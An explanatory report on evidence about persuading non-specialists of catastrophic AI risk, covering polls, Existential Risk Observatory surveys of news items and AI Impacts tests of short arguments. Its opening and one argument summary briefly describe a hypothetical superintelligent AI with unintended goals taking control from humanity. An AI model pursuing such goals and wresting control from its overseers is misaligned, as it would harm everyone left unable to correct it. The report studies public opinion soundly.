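# Persuading Non-Specialists About Catastrophic AI Risk: Evidence on Short Articles, Talks, Explainer Videos and Documentaries

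## What advocates are trying to change, and how persuasion is measured

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or permanently and severely disempowers humanity. People who take this possibility seriously usually argue that companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every intellectual task, and that nobody has a reliable method for making such a system pursue the goals its makers intend. They argue that a system with other goals, and with better plans than the people trying to correct it, might permanently take control from them. Critics dispute each of these claims, and many experts and much of the public think such a catastrophe is unlikely.

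Most of the people who could regulate or slow AI development are not AI specialists. They include voters and a policy-minded audience of legislators, their staff, officials and journalists. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual case for addressing the public: democratic governments respond to what voters want if voters care enough, but otherwise elites and institutions settle the policy, and the technology lobby is strong in the United States. The paper also argues against leading with extinction, which other advocates do on principle. To reach these audiences, advocates have produced articles, talks, documentaries and explainers, which are short articles or videos that teach a newcomer one subject or argument. Whether these change minds depends a good deal on what counts as a change.

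### What can change

Researchers measure at least seven different outcomes. A video can reach a large audience without changing any opinions, or change opinions without moving anyone to act.

| Outcome | What a researcher records |
|---|---|
| Being watched | Views, tickets, readers, minutes of attention |
| Awareness | Whether a person names AI, unprompted, among likely causes of human extinction |
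| Estimated probability | The chance a person gives to an AI catastrophe, often by a set date |
| Concern | How worried a person is, usually on a scale |
| Policy support | Whether a person favours a measure such as compulsory safety tests |
| Salience | How high a person ranks AI among the problems that matter |
| Action | Signing a petition, donating, writing to a legislator, voting |

A schoolteacher might watch a documentary about AI and raise her estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe this century from 5% to 20%. She favoured compulsory safety tests before the film and still does. Her rent remains the issue that decides her vote, and she doesn't write to anyone about AI. A researcher could accurately report either a large effect or none, depending on whether the survey asked only about probability or only about policy.

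American polls from the autumn of 2026 show the same gap nationally. The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults in late September. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reported that 64% held this view and about eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority. In *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, Mousicos (2026) described another poll, in which over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Quinnipiac University found that 86% favoured independent safety standards even if they slowed development.

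But AI is less salient to the public than several other issues. EconoTimes (2026), in *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, reported the Quinnipiac result alongside an October AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults, in which 85% named the economy among the most important issues in their vote, 69% named health care and 35% named AI. Trippenbach and colleagues report a similar pattern in an earlier survey by the Seismic Foundation, which questioned about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. Respondents ranked AI below war, unemployment, climate change and mental health in importance, although around 60% said they were concerned about losing control of it.

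In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats call the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. Yet Labow reports that similar shares of the two parties want the government to prioritise human control. The parties can evidently differ widely in how worried they are and still nearly agree on what the government should do, though the two polls asked different questions and "the risks of AI" covers much more than extinction.

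These starting levels affect what a test can find. If 86% of people already support a measure, even a video that persuades everyone else can add only 14 percentage points, and a result near zero may mean that few people were left to persuade. Salience has far more room to rise, but it may also be harder to raise, since AI has to displace concerns like rent or health care in a person's ranking, and an explainer about AI gives no reason to worry less about those.

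Action is the outcome advocates want most and researchers have the most trouble measuring. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment during the 2024 US elections, assigned people to follow particular creators online. Participants' policy preferences moved to the left, but their reports of voting and attending protests did not change. Turnout records also showed that 28% of participants had claimed to vote when they had not. A survey respondent's stated intention to write to their representative deserves at least as much suspicion.

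Attitudes can still be a useful guide to action. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, a review of 317 studies, covers 22 ways messages can differ. The relative effectiveness of messages was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. So if one article beats another at changing attitudes, it will probably beat it at changing behaviour too. The finding applies only to comparisons between messages, so it can't be used to predict how many letters to Congress a one-point rise in concern will produce.

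### Four kinds of evidence

Audience figures, which include views, box-office receipts and viewer-minutes (one viewer-minute is one minute of a video watched by one person), are the easiest evidence to collect. They measure reach, which is necessary for persuasion, but not what viewers thought before or after watching. Audiences also self-select, and people who choose a film about AI and extinction probably include many who already worry about it. A million views could therefore come from people the film persuaded or from people who already agreed with it.

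Trippenbach and colleagues looked at internet searches in the years when the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk and the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause drew worldwide coverage. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. This is decent evidence that the coverage did not lead people to search for more information. It is weaker evidence about belief, because a person can read a headline and become worried without searching for anything.

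In a pre-post design, researchers ask the same people the same questions before and after they see something, often with no comparison group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used this design with the audience at a Harvard book talk. The method is cheap and suits live events, where organisers can't easily split the audience into two groups. Because each person serves as their own baseline, even a small group can show a clear average change. But the method cannot separate the effect of the talk from the effects of answering the first questionnaire or of anything else that happened before the second. The sample is also self-selected, because people choose whether to attend and then whether to fill in the second form, and those who were bored may have left before doing so.

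A randomised experiment deals with most of this. Researchers randomly assign people to see the material or something else, then compare the groups. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except what they saw, so, in the words of EGAP's methods guide *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, differences between them "can be interpreted as effects", plus some random noise. The drawback is that the setting is artificial. Participants in an online experiment are paid to watch a video that many would have scrolled past at home, so the experiment measures the effect on people who had to watch. The effect on people who would have chosen to watch could be smaller, if they already agree, or larger, if they pay more attention.

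Rankings by perceived persuasiveness are based on how convincing people say they find a message. One version is MaxDiff, in which people repeatedly pick the most and least compelling of a few messages; Trippenbach and colleagues used it to compare extinction with jobs, children and other themes. Rankings are quick and let a campaign compare dozens of drafts in a single survey, but they don't measure how a message affects the people who rate it. The National Communication Association gives the example of anti-smoking advertisements. Smokers who are already trying to quit may rate the advertisements as more effective than other smokers do, in which case the ratings mostly reflect their agreement with the message.

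Researchers sometimes defend audience ratings by showing that people who rate a message highly also tend to hold the views it recommends. This describes differences between people, but a campaign has to choose between messages. The draft with the higher average rating can easily change fewer minds than another draft, even if the people who rate each draft highly are the ones who agree with it most. Only a study that measures the effect of both drafts can show which works better.

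### A worked example

As a hypothetical example, suppose researchers want to know whether a ten-minute video raises concern about AI, measured on a scale from 0 to 10. They recruit a group of people whose concern averages 5.0 at the start. They then randomly assign each person to watch either the video or ten minutes on an unrelated subject, such as bread-making. Afterwards, concern averages 6.0 in the group that watched the AI video and 5.6 in the bread-making group.

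A pre-post study would have included only the first group, and its authors would have reported a rise of 1.0. But concern also rose by 0.6 among people who had learned only about bread. Perhaps alarming news about AI broke that week, or perhaps answering questions about AI was enough to make people dwell on it. Whatever the cause, it presumably acted on the viewers of the AI video as well, so the effect of the video is the difference between the two changes:

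(6.0 − 5.0) − (5.6 − 5.0) = 0.4

The correction removes more than half of the apparent effect. In a real case it may not be this large, and it may even go in the other direction. If reassuring news had lowered concern in the bread-making group to 4.8, the effect of the video would have been 1.2, and the pre-post figure would have been too small.

Random noise adds further uncertainty. If individual changes in concern have a standard deviation of 2 points, which is plausible on a scale of this length, then with 200 people in each group the 95% margin of error on the effect is about 0.4 in either direction. A measured effect of 0.4 could therefore reflect a true effect of roughly zero to 0.8. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin shrinks to a little under 0.2. A test on fifty people will usually miss an effect of 0.4.

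The calculation also depends on people having been assigned to the groups at random. If the researchers had compared people who found the AI video themselves with members of an ordinary survey panel, the two groups would have differed before anyone watched it. People who seek out such videos may follow AI news more closely, so the week's headlines might have moved them by 0.9 and the panel by 0.6.

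### Demand effects and persistence

Even with a comparison group, results can be distorted by a demand effect, which is a shift in answers that occurs because participants guess what the researcher hopes to find. Viewers of a video about extinction can easily guess this, but people who watched a loaf rise cannot, so part of the 0.4 difference might reflect politeness rather than persuasion.

Most of the evidence on whether participants change their answers to suit researchers is reassuring. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five published political-science experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told a random share of them what the researchers expected. On average, the results did not change. Offering some participants money to answer as the researchers hoped shifted results in some cases, but produced no detectable shift across all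 the experiments together. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, review later work and also conclude that these effects are probably limited and that good design normally addresses them.

A post on a statistics blog, *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019), relays a researcher named Sood's explanation that people in online surveys may show no demand effects because they barely read the questions. If so, the absence of demand effects is little reassurance, since inattentive people will also miss much of an article's argument, and the experiment will understate the article's effect on someone who reads it.

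The setting matters more for AI risk. Mummolo and Peterson studied automated online surveys, and they note that demand effects in laboratories come mainly from the subtle cues researchers give participants in person. A talk is closer to a laboratory, because the speaker is in the room, has just spent an hour on the argument, and may well have helped write the questionnaire. Findings from anonymous online panels therefore only partly apply to that audience.

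Asking the same question twice may also alert people to what the researchers are testing, or tempt them to stay consistent with their earlier answer. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a survey experiment on automated nuclear weapons, defends the practice by citing Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, who compared designs with and without repeated questions and found similar results, with better precision when the questions were repeated. A later paper, *repeated measure designs in survey experiments*, notes that this conclusion rests on six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly experienced survey-takers. Even if the conclusion holds everywhere, it only addresses the effect of repeating a question, and a pre-post study without a comparison group still couldn't detect the 0.6.

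Persistence is the share of a measured effect that remains days, weeks or months later. Most tests record answers within minutes, while the material is still fresh. To measure persistence, researchers must survey both groups again later. If the viewers in the invented experiment average 5.7 after a month and the bread-making group averages 5.5, the remaining effect is 0.2, and persistence is 0.2 ÷ 0.4, or 50%. A researcher who followed only the viewers would find their concern still 0.7 above its starting level and would think that most of the original rise had lasted.

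### Short or long

Advocates with limited money and time have to choose between short and long formats. A short article or clip takes little effort to follow, so more people finish it, and it can reach people who would never spend an evening on the subject. But the case for existential risk has several steps, each with an obvious objection, and a three-minute clip has time to state most of the steps and defend perhaps one. A long talk or film can address the objections in turn. It will reach fewer people, though, and its audience is likely to be more self-selected, because people who find the topic silly are less willing to spend an hour on it.

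Research on other subjects offers only weak guidance on length. *More than scientists*, a study of climate-change videos, found longer messages somewhat more motivating. That result came from an exploratory analysis that explained only 3% of the variation in viewers' motivation, whereas the speaker's characteristics explained more than 21%. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), drawing on 1,149 studies, found that message design choices make little difference to persuasiveness on average. If length also makes little difference, short pieces should be the better choice because they reach more people. But length may matter more than other design choices, since a three-minute clip differs from an hour's talk much more than two wordings of a leaflet differ from each other.

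For the same total viewing time, a longer format reaches fewer people, so it has to move each of them more to have the same total effect. If 60,000 people watch the invented ten-minute video to the end, that makes 600,000 viewer-minutes, the same as for a one-hour talk with 10,000 viewers. At 0.4 points per viewer, the video adds 24,000 points of concern in total. The talk would have to move each viewer by 2.4 points to match it, which is a lot on a scale of 10. But if 25% of the video's effect and 75% of the talk's survive a month, the video's total falls to 6,000 points, and the talk needs an immediate effect of only 0.8 points per viewer to match it.

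The choice therefore depends on the immediate effect of each format and the share of that effect that lasts, both of which have to come from the cases. The sum also gives every viewer equal weight, but an advocate who wants a particular bill to pass might reasonably prefer an hour with the staff of one legislative committee to all 60,000 viewers of the video.

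## Fourteen news articles and clips tested on the public

The Existential Risk Observatory, an advocacy group that hopes to reduce the risk of human extinction by informing public debate, ran two of the earliest tests of short media about AI risk. In December 2022 and April 2023, it paid people on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit survey participants, to read an article or watch a clip. Americans saw fourteen items, seven in each round, and Dutch participants read three others in the first round. Newspapers, broadcasters and YouTubers had already published all of them, so the material was realistic, although people aren't normally paid to finish an article or clip.

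### How the surveys worked

*Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes the method of Alexia Georgiadis's paper on the first round. Georgiadis ran ten surveys, one for each item, with 50 participants each. Participants answered questions, read or watched their item, and then answered the same questions again. The second round repeated this with seven surveys of 50 Americans each. Both rounds therefore used a pre-post design with no comparison group.

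The main indicator comes from an open question that asked participants to list three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, in order of probability. Georgiadis counted a person as more aware if they named AI after seeing the item but not before, or if they moved AI up their list. For example, someone who wrote "nuclear war, a pandemic, an asteroid" beforehand and "nuclear war, AI, a pandemic" afterwards would count.

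The second indicator is the percentage chance that participants gave to AI causing human extinction in the next century. The April 2023 round added a third indicator, concern about existential risk from AI rated from 0 to 10, and some questions about pausing AI development.

The open question and the percentage can give very different impressions of the same people. About 7% of the Americans in the first round named AI before seeing anything, yet the average estimate of the chance of extinction from AI, across all 500 participants, was already 13.5%. In the discussion under the Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the post's writer explains that many people "would just give a number", sometimes a high one, even if they did not see the risk at all, so the Observatory trusts the open question more.

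### Results by item

In the first round, an average of 40% of participants became more aware, ranging from 26% (13 of 50) for the weakest item to 64% (32 of 50) for the strongest. The average estimate of the chance of extinction from AI rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

For the second round, the Existential Risk Observatory published figures for each item:

| Item | Became more aware | Rise in mean extinction estimate (points) | Rise in mean concern (0–10) |
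|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, on how to stop AI "going rogue" | 52% | about 8 | 1.5 |
| CNN, interview with the computer scientist Stuart Russell | 48% | about 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC, interview with the NYU professor Gary Marcus | 48% | about 9 | 1.3 |
| Time, article by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | about 11 | 1.3 |
| Time, article by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | between 30% and 48% | about 4 | 1.3 |
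| Fox News article on Geoffrey Hinton's warning | about 30% | about 4 | 0.9 |
| Fox News video of the White House responding to concerns | about 30% | about 8 | 0.7 |

Every item raised the average on every indicator, but the rankings differed between indicators. The Economist item came first on awareness but tied for fourth on extinction estimates with the Fox News video, which came last on concern.

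The two Time articles are the most interesting pair because they share an outlet. *The Only Way to Deal With the Threat From AI? Shut It Down* is by Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. *Why Uncontrollable AI Looks More Likely Than Ever* is by Barten and Yampolskiy. Yudkowsky's readers raised their estimates of the likelihood of extinction by about 11 points and the other article's readers by about 4, but concern rose by 1.3 in both groups. The blunter article may have persuaded people that extinction was more likely without frightening them more. *Existential Risk Observatory*, a directory entry on liveforever.club, lists Barten as the Observatory's founder. The group therefore reported one of its lowest scores for its own founder's article, which is a modest reason to trust its reporting.

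### How much of the ranking is chance

With only 50 people per item, the explanation may be unnecessary. If 50% of participants become more aware, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.14

or 14 percentage points in either direction. The Economist's 52% could thus reflect a true figure anywhere from 38% to 66%. The margin on the difference between two items is wider still, at 19 or 20 points, because both figures are uncertain. The 4 points between The Economist and CNN amount to two people, and tell us nothing about which is the better item. Even the 18 points between CNN and Fox News fall just inside the margin.

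The spread of scores in the second round, in April, is about what chance would produce if all seven items were equally effective. If each item truly made about 42% of people more aware, the gap between the highest and lowest scores would average around 19 points, compared with the actual gap of 22.

In the first round, however, the ten items spread over 38 points, while ten equally effective items would typically spread over about 21. Some of the first-round items almost certainly worked better than others, although the study provides little evidence about the order of those in the middle.

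In the second round, Fox News items raised awareness less often than the other items did, and this contrast is somewhat more reliable because it compares larger groups. About 30 of the 100 people who saw a Fox News item became more aware. Among the 250 who saw something else, the share was at least 45%, even assuming that Barten and Yampolskiy's article did no better than Fox News. That 15-point gap has a margin of error of about 11 points. The difference is probably real, but it was singled out because it stood out in the results, and such differences tend to shrink in repeat studies.

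Extinction estimates are noisier than awareness because a few people can change the average a lot. One participant who goes from 10% to 90% adds 1.6 points to the mean of a group of 50. The Observatory noticed that CNN and the Fox News video had large rises in the mean but some of the smallest rises in the median, which suggests that a few people accounted for most of the increase. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, which seems plausible when answers range from 0 to 100, the 7-point difference between the two Time articles has a margin of error of about 8 points. Yudkowsky's article may well have raised estimates more, but this test can't show that it did.

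When a commenter asked whether one could infer much from 300 people, the Observatory replied that a small sample is plenty for showing a change from 5% to 50%, and that only a difference of around 1% would need a much larger one. This is correct for testing whether people's answers changed after an item. It doesn't help with choosing which item to send to a relative or a legislator, because the differences between items are much smaller than the change from before to after.

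### Trust, length and format

The Observatory drew three conclusions about what makes an item effective. The first is that outlets people trust are more persuasive. More than 80% of participants expressed some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and Time, compared with 55% and 62% in the two Fox News surveys. Across both rounds, items from more trusted outlets tended to raise awareness more.

But the Fox News items also differed in content. One was a video of the White House responding to other people's concerns, while CNN and CNBC gave their airtime to experts who thought AI development should pause, so even a viewer who trusted Fox News completely would have heard less of an argument. Trust also doesn't explain the difference between the Time articles, if that difference is real, or the result for the Washington Post's opinion piece from the first round, which did much worse than trust in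 the newspaper would predict.

Peter Wildeford, commenting on Otto's summary, warned that people on Prolific are "quite liberal and quite educated", and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. The Observatory did not weight its results to correct for this, which makes its sample an odd one for testing Fox News. The channel's regular viewers might have found the same items more persuasive than anything in The Economist, and an advocate who wants to reach conservatives would be making a mistake to avoid Fox News because of these results.

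The second conclusion is that longer items work better. The share of people who became more aware rose with word count among articles and, slightly, with running time among videos. The Observatory asked for more data before anyone relied on this, and it was right to, because each trend rests on about seven items, each with a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points. The exceptions are also large. The Washington Post and Salon articles were of similar length, but Salon's raised awareness considerably more. CNN's clip from the first round was far above the trend for videos.

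Length may still help, but the longer articles also came from different writers and publications and may have devoted more of their space to extinction. To isolate the effect of length, a researcher would have to cut one article to several lengths and randomly assign readers to the versions.

The third conclusion is about format. In the first round, videos raised awareness by an average of 4.8 points more than articles did, and the paper reports that a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. That calculation treats each viewer as a separate piece of evidence, which is reasonable for testing whether these particular videos beat these particular articles. But there were only three videos, from Elon Musk, PewDiePie (a YouTube entertainer) and CNN, compared with seven articles, so one unusually good video could produce the whole result. All three Dutch items were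 also articles, so the comparison between formats is partly a comparison between Americans and Dutch people.

CNN's clip seems to have been that unusually good video, but commenters on Otto's summary offered different explanations for why it worked. The clip's title advertises a warning from the physicist Stephen Hawking. Geoffrey Miller suggested that it did well because Hawking had a reputation for genius and was less divisive than Musk or PewDiePie. Jakub Kraus replied that most of the clip, from 1:20 to the end at 5:51, is an interview with James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker and author. CNBC's article from the same round was mostly about Hawking, and its results were unremarkable. Kraus thought Barrat's smooth delivery might be the reason instead. These data can't show which explanation is right, because each speaker, outlet and script appeared only once.

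The findings on trust and format also seem somewhat at odds. Participants said they trusted mainstream media more than YouTube channels, but video was the winning format in the first round, and one of the videos was by one of the best-known YouTubers in the world. Perhaps trust matters less when someone is entertaining, or perhaps CNN's name helped the other two videos. In the second round, only Fox News had both a labelled article and a labelled video. The two tied on awareness, the video did better on extinction estimates, and the article did slightly better on concern. Controlled comparisons, in which people get the same words as text or as video, are a much better guide to the effect of format.

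The summary also reports that women's views shifted 4.3 points more than men's, and that the views of people with a bachelor's degree shifted 3.0 points more than those of people without one. These comparisons use all 500 participants, so small group size is less of a problem. Still, a study that compares people by age, gender, education, country and occupation will sometimes find a difference by chance, and the education result is the weaker of the two.

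### What a comparison group would have shown

Ranking aside, the studies seem to show that a few minutes with almost any of these items makes many people more likely to name AI as an extinction risk. The main doubt is how many would have named it anyway.

The questions themselves might be responsible. Before seeing their item, participants had to say how likely AI was to cause human extinction, and those in the April round had also considered whether companies or the government should pause AI training. Participants asked again to list three causes of extinction might well have added AI, even after spending ten minutes on an item about bread-making. The news cannot be responsible, because only minutes passed between the two sets of questions.

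Two British surveys give a rough idea of how much more often people name AI when a question mentions it. *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) used the same kind of open question as the Observatory and estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI. The year before, YouGov had offered people a list of possible causes, and 17% chose AI. People also picked fewer items from YouGov's list than they wrote down for Elsey and Moss, so the 8-point difference probably understates the effect of the prompt. If the Observatory's questions had a similar effect, they would explain perhaps a quarter of the 40% who became more aware. They could explain more, because they mentioned only AI, while YouGov's list included several other threats.

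As another rough check, about 30% of the Fox News video's viewers became more aware, though it contained perhaps the least argument of any item. Simply raising the subject could therefore account for 30 points of The Economist's 52, leaving 22 for its argument. This split understates the effect of The Economist's argument if the Fox News clip was itself persuasive, but it suggests that the headline figures overstate what the arguments achieved. At least one later test of short written arguments did include a control text.

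Another criticism is that the awareness score counts upward moves but doesn't subtract downward ones. Vasco Grilo raised a version of this about the percentage indicator, which treats a person whose estimate falls as if it hadn't changed. For the open question, the flaw matters less than it might appear. Suppose an item has no effect and people add or drop AI at random, so the share of the group naming AI is 12% both before and after. At most 12% can drop it, so at most 12% can newly add it. Anyone who moves AI up the list must come from the 12% who named it at first. Random changes therefore can't produce a score above 12%, and they would reach 12% only if everyone who named AI at first either dropped it or moved it up. The scores in these studies ran from 26% to 64%.

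Percentages are more vulnerable because almost anyone might answer 10% one minute and 12% the next. The rise in the mean from 13.5% to 20.3% avoids this problem, since decreases in some people's answers offset increases in others'. Otto told Grilo that the full paper also analysed changes in the mean.

It is also unclear what these people had changed their minds about. Elsey and Moss suggest two reasons why more people choose AI from a list than name it unprompted. Some may never have thought of it, but find it plausible when they see it. Others may have thought of it already and kept quiet because they feared looking silly. An article in Time would help both groups, but only the first would have learned anything. The second would merely have discovered that AI is a respectable answer. (For an advocate this may be nearly as useful, since people who are embarrassed by a subject presumably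 don't raise it with their representatives either.)

In the first round, 60% of participants did not become more aware, and fewer than one in ten had named AI at the start. So more than half left AI off a list of three likely causes of extinction only minutes after reading or watching something about AI causing extinction. Some were surely inattentive. Others must have followed the argument and still thought climate change, nuclear war and disease were bigger threats, which is a reasonable response to a short news item. Neither round included a follow-up survey. Otto cites earlier research in which about half of such effects lasted, but the experiments on opinion articles that surveyed their readers again later are better evidence of persistence.

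### Support for a pause

Support for policy also changed. The April 2023 surveys took place soon after the Future of Life Institute's open letter asked for a six-month pause on training AI systems more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium* reports whether participants thought AI companies should pause, and whether the government should impose a pause if the companies didn't.

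The share who answered "yes" about the companies rose from 24% before the items to 39% afterwards. For a pause imposed by the government, it rose from 22% to 35%. The post gives more prominence to the combined share for "yes" and "maybe", which rose from 61% to 73% on the companies question and from 56% to 69% on the government question. The combined figures make support look broader than it was. On the government question, "maybe" stayed at 34%, so the net change was a 13-point shift from "no" to "yes".

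*Polls and surveys*, by the campaign group PauseAI, credits the Observatory with finding that American support for a government-mandated pause had risen from 56% to 66%. The 56% matches the April 2023 figure for "yes" and "maybe" combined. If the 56% came from there, only 22% of participants had said "yes".

The CNN and CNBC clips did best on these questions. Afterwards, 54% of each audience favoured a pause by the companies. Both clips mentioned a pause in the title and showed an expert recommending one. People are unsurprisingly more willing to endorse a policy just after watching a professor recommend it, so the result doesn't show that worry about extinction caused the change. Participants in the first round did not become more favourable to military involvement in AI development, so the items don't seem to have increased support for every kind of government action.

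Participants also rated how likely they were to vote in a referendum on a pause, from 0 to 10. Ratings rose by 1.5 points after CNN's clip and Yudkowsky's article, by 1.2 after CNBC's clip, and by only 0.1 after the Fox News article and 0.3 after the Fox News video. These ratings don't show which way people would vote, and an intention to vote in an imaginary referendum is weak evidence of action.

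### Unprompted awareness from 2022 to 2026

Before seeing an item, participants in each survey were asked to name three causes of extinction. The Existential Risk Observatory has kept asking Americans on Prolific this question, and counts a person as aware if their answers include AI, robots or computers. "Technology" alone doesn't count. Otto gives the results up to December 2025, and the Observatory added another in the summer of 2026.

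| Survey | Named AI | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | ±3 points |
| April 2023 | 12% | ±3 points |
| April 2024 | 15% | ±4 points |
| December 2025 | 24% | ±5 points |
| Summer 2026 | 34% | ±5 points |

The first increase, from 6.9% to 12.3%, was growth of 78%. The Observatory reports it as 178% because 12.3 is 178% of 6.9. Each round had about 350 people, so the 5.4-point rise has a margin of error of a little over 4 points. The rise is probably real but possibly quite small. The next increase, from 12% to 15%, could easily be noise. The last two are unlikely to be due to chance, and the rise from 7% to 34% over the whole period is far too large to be sampling error.

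Otto calls the method rough and warns against relying too heavily on any single figure, because some participants clearly don't take the questions seriously and some contradict themselves. These problems presumably affected every round, so they distort the trend across rounds less than they distort the individual figures.

The growing political divide over AI risk is harder to dismiss. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023. By 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. Of the two groups, only liberals became more concerned, and Prolific over-represents them. The liberal lean of the Observatory's sample would hardly have mattered in 2023, but by 2026 it could have made the national rise look steeper than it was.

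Elsey and Moss provide the best outside check on the level. They put the open question to 1,452 adults in Great Britain between 31 July and 2 August 2024, also through Prolific, and weighted the answers by age, ethnicity, gender, region, education and vote in that year's general election. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and a person checked them. Climate change came first at 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction at 42%, pandemics at 37% and cosmic events such as asteroids at 25%. AI came just behind natural disasters at 9%, lower than the 15% the Observatory found in the United States a few months earlier. PauseAI's list gives the Observatory's figure for Britain and the Netherlands as 19%, about twice as high. The date, the weighting and the rules for sorting answers may have contributed to that difference, which is as large as the latest rise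 in the American series.

The open-ended question also lets people name only three causes, so someone who ranks AI fourth counts as unaware. When a commenter raised this, the Observatory's author replied that very few people would have three other significant extinction concerns. But in the British survey, about 1,300 of the 1,452 participants named three distinct kinds of threat, and the great majority did so without mentioning AI.

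Respondents can name only a limited number of risks, so AI's share can also rise when another risk's share falls. Elsey and Moss found that supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, tended to be the most likely to name AI. They suspect this is because these voters seldom name climate change, which leaves room for another risk. Americans probably worried less about pandemics in 2026 than in December 2022, and this may explain some of the increase in AI's share.

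People report far more worry when the question mentions the subject. In Britain, YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) found that the share choosing AI from a list of extinction threats rose from 7% in February 2022 to 17% fifteen months later, while no other threat on the list rose. In the United States, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, within a few months of the Observatory's 34% result. The two figures are compatible, but an advocate could honestly describe the public as either mostly worried or mostly unaware.

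The series can't show what caused the rise. The Observatory post attributes it to faster progress in AI, what it calls "the rogue AI summer" of 2026, and the media attention that both received. News coverage probably did contribute, but the early figures suggest that it affects the general public much less than it affects paid participants. Between December 2022 and April 2023, ChatGPT became famous, the open letter on a pause made headlines around the world and Time published both of its articles. At least 80% of the participants in every April survey had heard of ChatGPT. Yet only 12% of them named AI before they saw their item, 5 points more than in December, whereas a few minutes with one of the better items moved nearly half of them.

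## One-paragraph arguments and short readings

A news item has a headline, an outlet's name and often a famous scientist, any of which might help persuade readers. Katja Grace and Nathan Young tested arguments with most of these removed and reported the results in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, published by AI Impacts, a research group best known for surveying AI researchers. They ran four polls of about 570 Americans in total, with 500 in the main one. Grace calls the work "small and scrappy", but it included a control text, which the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys lacked.

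Participants first estimated the chance that very advanced AI, if developed, would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of eleven short texts, said whether they understood it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again. Ten of the texts argued that AI is an existential risk. The control text was introduced the same way, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

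In the main poll, 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average rise for the ten real arguments was about 1.3 percentage points, compared with nearly 7 points for the Observatory's full articles and clips. With 500 participants, the 5-point gap between the shares who raised and lowered their estimates has a margin of error of about 5 points, so even the direction of the effect is slightly uncertain.

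The results also depended on whether people used a slider, clicked a button for a range such as 5–25%, or typed a number. Slider users changed their answers much more often, in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. A slider therefore makes a text seem to change more people's minds than it does.

People who used buttons gave lower estimates from the start. Young suspects that the "under 1%" and "1–5%" buttons made low answers seem more acceptable. Buttons can also exaggerate small changes, because AI Impacts converted each range to roughly its geometric mean, which is √(1 × 5) ≈ 2% for the 1–5% button and √(5 × 25) ≈ 11% for the 5–25% button. Someone whose private estimate rose from 4% to 6% would count as a rise of about 9 points, and it would not take many such people to produce the average rise of 1.3 points.

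### What a paragraph can carry

AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets out each argument as a few premises, with some counterarguments. "Catastrophic tools", which was among the three most effective arguments in the poll, goes roughly like this:

1. Some technologies other than AI would probably endanger humanity if anyone developed them.
2. AI will greatly speed up the development of harmful technologies.
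3. AI will also give many more people access to them.
4. Therefore, developing AI poses an existential risk.

Most readers can think of an example for the first premise, such as an engineered virus, and anyone who has watched a chatbot write a program can imagine the next two. The weak point is the step to the conclusion, because a dangerous technology has to be used before it kills anyone, and it has to overcome whatever defences exist by then. AI Impacts lists two counterarguments. Developing a catastrophic technology may not make its use very likely, and technologies capable of causing extinction may not be feasible soon, even with advanced AI. An advocate could respond to both, but would need more space than a one-paragraph argument allows.

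"Competent non-aligned agents" is the argument closest to the usual case for AI risk. It depends almost entirely on the claim that nobody will work out how to make AI systems' goals compatible with human welfare, but it gives no reason to believe this. A reader whose chatbot has always been helpful will probably doubt that claim.

Paragraphs should therefore work best when readers already believe most of the premises, and the poll results are at least consistent with this.

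### Adding counterarguments

In the first poll, each argument appeared with its counterarguments underneath. Of the 40 people, 21 lowered their estimate of the risk, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. Many of those who lowered it said they found the argument fairly compelling. This confused Grace and Young, who eventually suspected that the counterarguments were lowering the estimates. When they removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose overall.

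A split as lopsided as 21 to 7 would happen by chance only about 1% of the time if rises and falls were equally likely. The first poll and the main one differed mostly in how many people lowered their estimate, which was 53% with the counterarguments present and only 15% without them. The shares who raised their estimate were similar, at about 18% with the counterarguments and 20% without. The counterarguments apparently had little effect on people whom the argument would have persuaded anyway, and mostly affected people who would otherwise have left their answer alone.

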